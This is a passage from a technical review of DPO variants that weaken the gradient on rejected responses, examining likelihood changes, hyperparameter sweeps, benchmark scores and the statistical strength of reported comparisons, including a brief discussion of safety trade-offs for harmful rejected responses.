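The increase was much larger on LLaMA-7B after extended supervised fine-tuning, which also trains on rejected answers. The log-probability of rejected responses rose by 0.15 with ordinary DPO, 0.27 with the sequence gate and 2.17 with the token gate, which makes a response almost nine times as likely. Overlap could explain this too, but ordinary DPO raises the probability of a rejected response only when the ratio exceeds 1. If these figures are measured against the model from before the extended stage, part of the increase may have come from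 training on the rejected answers in that stage.

Mouiche and Bahi count 38 of 40 gated combinations as reducing the collapse of rejected responses, all except these two LLaMA-7B runs. They treat values closer to zero as healthier, so a model that preference training had not changed at all would score perfectly. The count is therefore little help in judging whether the gates left enough suppression in place.

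### What the sweeps leave out

The threshold controls how much suppression a developer gives up. Raising the sequence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the gradient factor for a rejected response with a geometric mean of 0.15 from 0.92 to 0.08. Chosen responses still gained likelihood over this range, so chosen likelihood does not show when the gate has begun to shut off the gradient from useful rejected responses.

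The first version of the paper guarded against this by counting a setting as successful only if chosen responses became more likely, rejected responses became less likely, and the "preference gap closure" stayed below 4 log units. The revised paper drops the last condition, and the successful range for the sequence threshold widens from 0.08–0.15 to 0.05–0.20. If gap closure means the margin lost relative to DPO, the default gates would fail the old test in the main experiment, where they lost 5.97 and 5.55 log units.

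The token version succeeded at every threshold tested, from 0.001 to 0.01, but those settings are similar. For a response whose quantile is close to zero, the factor falls only from 0.49 at the lowest threshold to 0.38 at the highest. None of these settings comes close to DPO, so the sweep could hardly have found the point at which the gate becomes too weak.

Lowering the steepness $\alpha$ keeps more suppression. With the sequence gate, the chosen change stayed between +3.31 and +3.87 as $\alpha$ went from 10 to 90. In the running example, the factor is 0.38 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.01 at $\alpha = 90$. An improbable response can therefore keep over a third of its relative weight with no clear loss of chosen likelihood. However, a low $\alpha$ also attenuates fluent responses to some extent, since one with a geometric mean of 0.3 gets a factor of 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$. The activation rates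 stayed almost constant across this sweep, largely by definition, because $\alpha$ does not determine which responses lie below the threshold.

Cho and colleagues varied BDPO's $\lambda$ with all other settings fixed. BDPO beat DPO at every value they tried, on both instruction-following and grade-school mathematics, and $\lambda = 0.5$ did best overall. They describe both extremes, DPO ($\lambda = 1$) and training on the chosen response alone ($\lambda = 0$), as generally undesirable.

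This sweep also tests a narrower range of attenuation than it seems to. BDPO's factor equals $\lambda$ at the first step, but on long answers it soon falls close to zero at almost any setting, which could explain why the results were robust.

### When the rejected response is harmful

Weaker suppression matters most when the rejected response is dangerous. A clumsy summary does little damage if it remains fairly likely, but if the rejected response gives instructions for making a weapon, a developer may want training to keep lowering its probability long after the model has learned to prefer the refusal.

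If the model writes such a response fluently, with a typical token probability of 0.5, the sequence gate leaves the push at full strength, and for a long response it will do so throughout training. MinorDPO and BDPO instead remove the push after the response's probability falls slightly, and rely on the refusal becoming more likely. That can be enough for a given request, because once the model refuses with probability 0.99, all other answers share the remaining 0.01. It offers less protection on requests where training has not made the refusal so likely.

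A harder case is an answer that is improbable after a plain request but becomes likely when an attacker rewords the request or supplies the answer's opening words. Gate-DPO measures probability only after the prompt in the dataset, so it could stop pushing down a response that is still easy to elicit. Ordinary DPO would push it down further, but this helps against the attack only if the effect carries over to the attacker's prompt. That is doubtful because the probability of unrelated text also fell sharply, which suggests that DPO lowered probabilities broadly and learned less about this kind of answer than the drop in the answer's own probability implies.

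Keeping the full rejected gradient is not always safer, either. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, DPO made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests because most of the rejected responses were refusals, so attenuation might have helped.

The main papers on gates and bounds do not report measuring whether weaker suppression makes models less safe. Mouiche and Bahi leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work, Cho and colleagues tested only instruction-following and mathematics, and Huang and colleagues tested models that handle images for hallucination and general ability. The closest evidence is from Ma and colleagues, who found Balanced-DPO's answers less harmful than DPO's on both of their safety datasets. But Balanced-DPO strengthens the relative push on some rejected responses and weakens it on others, and it also changes the overall weight, so the result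 does not isolate the effect of weaker suppression.

A developer can vary the trade-off from pair to pair. Gates already assign each pair its own factor, so it would be simple to fix the factor at 1 wherever annotators have marked the rejected response as unsafe. Those pairs would keep DPO's full gradient from the rejected response, and the risk of squeezing that comes with it.

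## Do higher chosen likelihoods give better responses?

Attenuation usually makes chosen responses more likely, but this does not necessarily improve the responses the model generates. A chosen response is only the better of two answers in the dataset, so a model can improve by moving probability from it to an even better response, which lowers the chosen likelihood.

### The case for letting chosen responses fall

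In *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that some fall is normal. Take the average log-ratio over responses that the reference model itself would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

Any training that changes the model's output distribution lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's outputs, because the KL divergence between the two models is zero only when they agree. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes its outputs resemble those responses, so the likelihoods of the chosen responses should tend to fall too.

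The exact solution of the reinforcement learning problem behind DPO makes this argument stronger. In that solution the log-ratio of a response is $R/\beta - \log Z$. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then $\log Z = m/\beta + s^2/(2\beta^2)$, and a response becomes more likely only if

$$R - m > \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

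With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a response has to be more than five standard deviations better than average for its likelihood to rise. A chosen response one standard deviation above the mean would have $r^+ = 10 - 50 = -40$, and a rejected one equally far below it would have $r^- = -60$. The chosen response's fall is more than three times the 11.90 that Mouiche and Bahi measured under DPO, yet this model is the best the objective allows. Real rewards have an upper limit and real training stops early, so these numbers are exaggerated, but a large fall in chosen likelihood is still compatible with success.

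The average response can improve even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives an adequate answer (scored 5) with probability 0.45, a poor one (scored 2) with probability 0.45 and an excellent one (scored 9) with probability 0.10. The dataset contains only the adequate answer, which is chosen, and the poor one, which is rejected. If training changes the probabilities to 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60, the average score rises from 4.05 to 7.25. If the adequate answer had instead gained all the probability that the poor one lost, the average would be only 5.25.

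The argument is weak because DPO has no data about the excellent answer. Probability moves to that answer only if what the model learns from the pair generalises in the right direction. In Ren and Sutherland's measurements, the gains went to the greedy response, which was already highly probable and need not be the best. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the models became more likely to answer unsafe requests. A falling chosen likelihood therefore does not prove damage, but the identity does not guarantee that the probability has moved to better responses.

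### Likelier chosen responses and worse answers

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., 2024) compared the likelihood of preferred responses with the performance of models trained by methods such as DPO and IPO. Neither a higher likelihood nor a larger margin over rejected responses reliably improved performance, and both could make it worse. Models with higher likelihoods recalled factual patterns better, while those with slightly lower likelihoods gave more varied output, which helped on unfamiliar prompts. Too much variety can also be harmful, however. This suggests that methods should aim for a moderate chosen likelihood rather than the highest possible one.

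A comparison by Im and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with DPO, their own N-DPO, and two methods that support the chosen response directly. In the table, "win rate" is the length-corrected score against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and "tests" is the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral-7B win rate | Mistral-7B tests | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | Llama-3.1-8B tests | OLMo-7B win rate | OLMo-7B tests |
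|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.17 | 0 | 18.84 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |

Both supporting methods had lower win rates than DPO on all three models. With the likelihood term, Llama's win rate dropped from 18.84 to 4.12. DPO-Positive barely changed the win rates of Mistral and OLMo, so its penalty may have stopped them from learning much. Im and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

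The seven tests give a different ranking. DPO lowered scores on every model, DPO-Positive raised them on every model, and the likelihood term had the best result on Mistral. These are multiple-choice tests, which evaluation software usually scores by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. A method that keeps the probability of sensible text high should do well on them, even if it does little to improve the answers the model writes. So whether it helps to keep the chosen response likely depends partly on which kind of score a developer cares about.

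N-DPO keeps the chosen likelihood near its starting level, and it beat DPO on both measures for all three models. Im and colleagues report a relative gain of more than 20% in Llama's length-corrected win rate, but the rise they list, from 21.72 to 24.97, is only 15%. Llama's raw win rate rose by 3.4 points, which is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. N-DPO also normalises by length, which could have produced the gain by itself, but performance improved further when Im and colleagues added the regulariser.

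### How DPO can help despite displacement

DPO can improve answers even when displacement lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. Im and colleagues explain this by noting that a few outlier tokens account for much of the lost likelihood.

A chosen response can become less likely overall even when almost all of its tokens become more likely. For example, if 199 tokens in a 200-token response gain 0.02 log units each and the other loses 10, the total changes by 3.98 − 10 = −6.02, which makes the response about 400 times less likely.

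Whether the remaining token matters depends on its initial probability. If it was 0.001, the model would hardly ever have written the token, so losing it changes almost nothing. If it was 0.5, the model now nearly always writes something else there, which could be a synonym or a mistake. The total log-probability is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much the model's writing has changed.

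This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is observational. The experiment did not change the outlier tokens alone and then judge the answers. N-DPO comes closest, since it shrank the outliers and left the other tokens mostly unchanged. But its answers improved, which suggests that either the outliers did some harm or something else in N-DPO helped.

### Which half of the pair matters

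In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones, which had a relatively limited effect. In their theory, contrast between the two responses helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. They also show that DPO effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in a setting where the model generates new pairs during training.

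This suggests that weakening the rejected gradient would lose little, but it does not show that chosen likelihood has to rise for responses to improve. Pan and colleagues changed what the chosen responses contained, which is different from making the model more likely to repeat them. Better chosen responses can also help under ordinary DPO, where their likelihood may fall.

The finding also seems to conflict with that of the OLMo 3 team, who gained nothing from better models until they added contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. If only the quality of the chosen response mattered, the better models should have been enough. The two results are easier to reconcile if a rejected response has to be clearly worse than the chosen one but its exact quality matters little beyond that.

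### BDPO's scores

Cho and colleagues report the best-controlled scores for a method that explicitly bounds the rejected term. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the chosen responses, then compared several preference methods. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
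| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | not tested | not tested |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest each time. On the small model, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 23.03 on IFEval. DPO raised that by 2.22 points and BDPO by 4.12, a respectable improvement for a change that adds no training time.

The IFEval total is based on a small number of answers. It averages four accuracies, all computed from the same answers, which the program marks strictly or leniently and counts by prompt or by instruction. Under strict marking, BDPO met all the instructions in 115 prompts and DPO in 101 at 0.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the counts were 376 and 362. Both differences are 14 prompts, or 2.6 percentage points. If the two methods' answers are treated as independent, the standard errors are 2.4 points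 at 0.5 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion.

On the 1,319 grade-school problems in GSM8K, BDPO solved 395 and DPO solved 362, a difference of 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.8. The three results combined are about two standard errors from zero. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably be a more sensitive test.

None of this includes the variation between training runs, because Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. They also picked the best-performing learning rate and number of epochs for each algorithm. That keeps the comparison between methods fair, but if they picked these settings using the benchmark scores, every score is the best of several attempts and is somewhat inflated.

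MinorDPO and BDPO are nearly the same method on long responses, yet their scores differ by 1.10 points, more than half of BDPO's lead over DPO. Either the first few training steps matter a great deal or differences of this size can arise by chance. The evidence favours BDPO over DPO, but it only weakly supports the bound itself as the reason.

### GAW-PO and low values of beta

Dutulescu and colleagues used a wider set of tests and three seeds for each result. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 averaged 39.86 after supervised fine-tuning, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 after GAW-PO. If the benchmarks vary independently, the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of only about 0.2 for the gap of 0.97 between DPO and GAW-PO, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

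However, the gap varies by benchmark. Scores rose by 4.36 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 3.42 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, but fell by 3.50 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Without BBH and LiveCodeBench, the average lead over DPO is 0.33 points.

A bigger problem is that the two methods used different learning rates. The DPO baseline used $2\times10^{-6}$ and GAW-PO used $1\times10^{-5}$, five times as high. The lower rate is a reasonable choice for DPO because it follows the OLMo 3 recipe, but the comparison mixes the effect of token weights with that of larger steps. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the higher rate and varied $\beta$, the two behaved similarly at high values of $\beta$, including those around the $0.1$ used in the headline comparison.

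GAW-PO and DPO differ most when $\beta$ is low and the model can move far from its starting point. DPO performed best near $\beta = 0.02$ and collapsed below that. GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, the lowest value tested, where it averaged 47.82. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 70.35 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 76.63, and its BBH score rose from 49.81 to 67.79. GAW-PO's best setting also beat DPO's best setting in the sweep, which is a fairer comparison than the headline one.

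Attenuation seems to have helped here by making aggressive training workable. Even the uniform-weight control at $\beta = 0.002$ scored 3.74 points above GAW-PO's headline result at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who used a constant factor near one half and lowered $\beta$ would therefore have gained most of the benefit without computing token weights.

These results are only scores, so they don't show whether the chosen responses became more or less likely. A low $\beta$ permits large changes in likelihood, and the identity in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* implies that the reference model's own outputs lose more likelihood as the trained model moves further from the reference. The best GAW-PO model could therefore give its chosen responses a lower likelihood than a worse model trained at $\beta = 0.1$.

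### Scores for the other gates

The other adaptive methods provide weaker evidence. CW-DPO kept most of its lead over DPO when a constant replaced its adaptive weight. AdaDPO's win rate depended heavily on the cap on its ratio, so it is hard to predict how the method would perform elsewhere. ACPO strengthens the gradient from the chosen response as well as weakening the gradient from the rejected one, so its scores reflect the combined effect of both changes.

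### Gate-DPO's pairwise test

Mouiche and Bahi claim most explicitly that healthier likelihoods lead to better answers. They made 32 comparisons between gated models and their ungated counterparts, across two base models (Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B), four objectives, two kinds of gate and two judges (GPT-4 and GPT-5.4). The gated models' win rates ranged from 52.0% to 68.7%.

They call this a pilot study, and it is small. They ran each comparison twice on 30 UltraFeedback prompts and combined the results. The judge had to pick one of the two answers.

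The reported percentages do not fit this design. With 60 judgements and no ties, every win rate must be a multiple of 1/60, or about 1.67 points. The nearest possible values to 52.0% are 51.7% and 53.3%, and the nearest to 68.7% are 68.3% and 70.0%. Averaging the rates from two runs of 30 gives the same set of possible values. Both percentages would fit 150 judgements, with 78 and 103 wins, which could mean five runs instead of two, but that is only a guess. The description cannot be right as it stands, though the error may be harmless.

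Repeating the runs also adds little information. Both runs used the same seeds to generate the answers and to decide which answer the judge saw first, and the judge ran at temperature 0, which makes its decisions nearly deterministic. The second run should therefore mostly repeat the first, so the effective sample is closer to 30 than to 60, and even five runs would not increase it much.

| Independent judgements | Standard error at 50% | Approximate 95% margin | Wins needed to rule out an even split |
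|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | ±18 points | 21 (70%) |
| 60 | 6.5 points | ±13 points | 39 (65%) |

The last column uses an exact two-sided test at the 5% level. With 30 independent judgements, even the best of the 32 results is not significant. With 60 it would be, but the highest of 32 noisy results will often look impressive even when the true differences are small. A result of 52.0% is almost no evidence about which model is better.

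The agreement across all 32 comparisons is harder to dismiss. It is some evidence of a real difference, but weaker evidence than 32 independent wins would be, because the comparisons overlap heavily. The two judges scored the same answers, which leaves 16 pairs of models. Each ungated model appears in two of those pairs, and all the pairs use the same 30 prompts. A few prompts that happen to suit gated models could therefore tilt many of the results at once. Judging how strong the evidence is would require a larger set of prompts.

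Mouiche and Bahi followed Ren and Sutherland's protocol and told the judge to choose the response closer in meaning to a reference answer. This does not always identify the better response, because the judge can reject a useful answer that takes a different approach from the reference or choose a bad one that mentions the right subject.

In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked to describe the sea from a beach. The DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. The gated model gave instructions for turning a photograph into a 3D model, then also began repeating itself. GPT-5.4 preferred the DPO response, presumably because it was at least about the sea. On a question about Ecuador, GPT-5.4 preferred the gated model's response, a readable but unhelpful paragraph, to the DPO model's, which repeated an invented name over 20 times.

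Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that both kinds of model often produced repetitive text, and attribute this to the small training budget of about 5,000 pairs. The models had also trained on Anthropic's dialogues, whereas the test prompts came from UltraFeedback. The pilot therefore often compares two repetitive answers to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Reducing repetition is an improvement, but the benefit may not carry over to a model that already writes well. Mouiche and Bahi name human judgements, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as next steps.

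### Whether the likelihood gain is the cause

Even if attenuation improves answers, the chosen likelihood may play no part in the improvement. Attenuation also keeps the model closer to its starting point, adds supervised training on the chosen response and changes the effective size of each step. None of the experiments above varies the chosen likelihood while holding these other factors fixed.

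Some results count against a simple causal link between higher chosen likelihood and better responses. On Pythia-410M, the token gate raised chosen likelihood slightly more than the sequence gate for all four objectives, but the sequence gate had the higher win rate in 11 of 16 matched settings in the pairwise test. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the reversal is weak evidence, but it does not support such a link.

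The gated models also won where the baseline had caused little or no displacement. DPO had lowered LLaMA-7B's chosen log-probability on the Anthropic dialogues by only 0.06, and Cal-DPO had raised Pythia-410M's by 1.03. If the benefit came from preventing displacement, gating should have made little difference in these cases. These wins therefore suggest another mechanism or a bias in the test.

In a 100-epoch experiment by Cho and colleagues, the likelihood term raised the probability of the chosen responses almost to 1. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the model trained this way produced a long chain of meaningless fractions. The BDPO model, which raised chosen likelihood far less, reached 3 or −3 after a muddled intermediate line. One prompt is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if memorising the training answers raises their likelihood and damages everything else.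 In the ordinary training runs, the model trained with the likelihood term also scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K.

Quality can also change while chosen likelihood stays similar. Im and colleagues added their regulariser to SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses length-normalised likelihood as its reward and has no reference model. Compared with plain SimPO on Llama, chosen likelihoods were similar and rejected ones fell much further. The average on the seven general tests rose by 2.55 points, but the length-corrected win rate dropped from 26.74 to 25.54. The better test scores came with stronger suppression of rejected responses, which attenuation is meant to weaken.

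The strongest evidence that displacement itself can do harm is still the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which filtering out pairs of similar responses prevented the fall in chosen likelihood and restored refusals. However, the filter changed the training data as well as the likelihoods. The lost probability also went to answers of the opposite kind, which is much more serious than a drift from one acceptable answer to another.

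Independent testing would help to separate real effects from favourable choices of model, benchmark and settings. The main scores for BDPO, GAW-PO and Gate-DPO all come from the groups that proposed them. Other groups have tested some methods as baselines, with mixed results. Cho and colleagues found that MinorDPO scored 0.80 points higher than DPO on IFEval, consistent with the improvement Xie and colleagues reported on mathematics. DPO-Positive beat DPO in both of their tests on the small Qwen model but was slightly worse at 7 billion parameters, and it had lower win rates than DPO on all three of Im and colleagues' models. IPO, which greatly reduced displacement on Pythia-410M, averaged 40.66 in the OLMo 3 comparison by Dutulescu and colleagues, slightly below DPO's 41.02.
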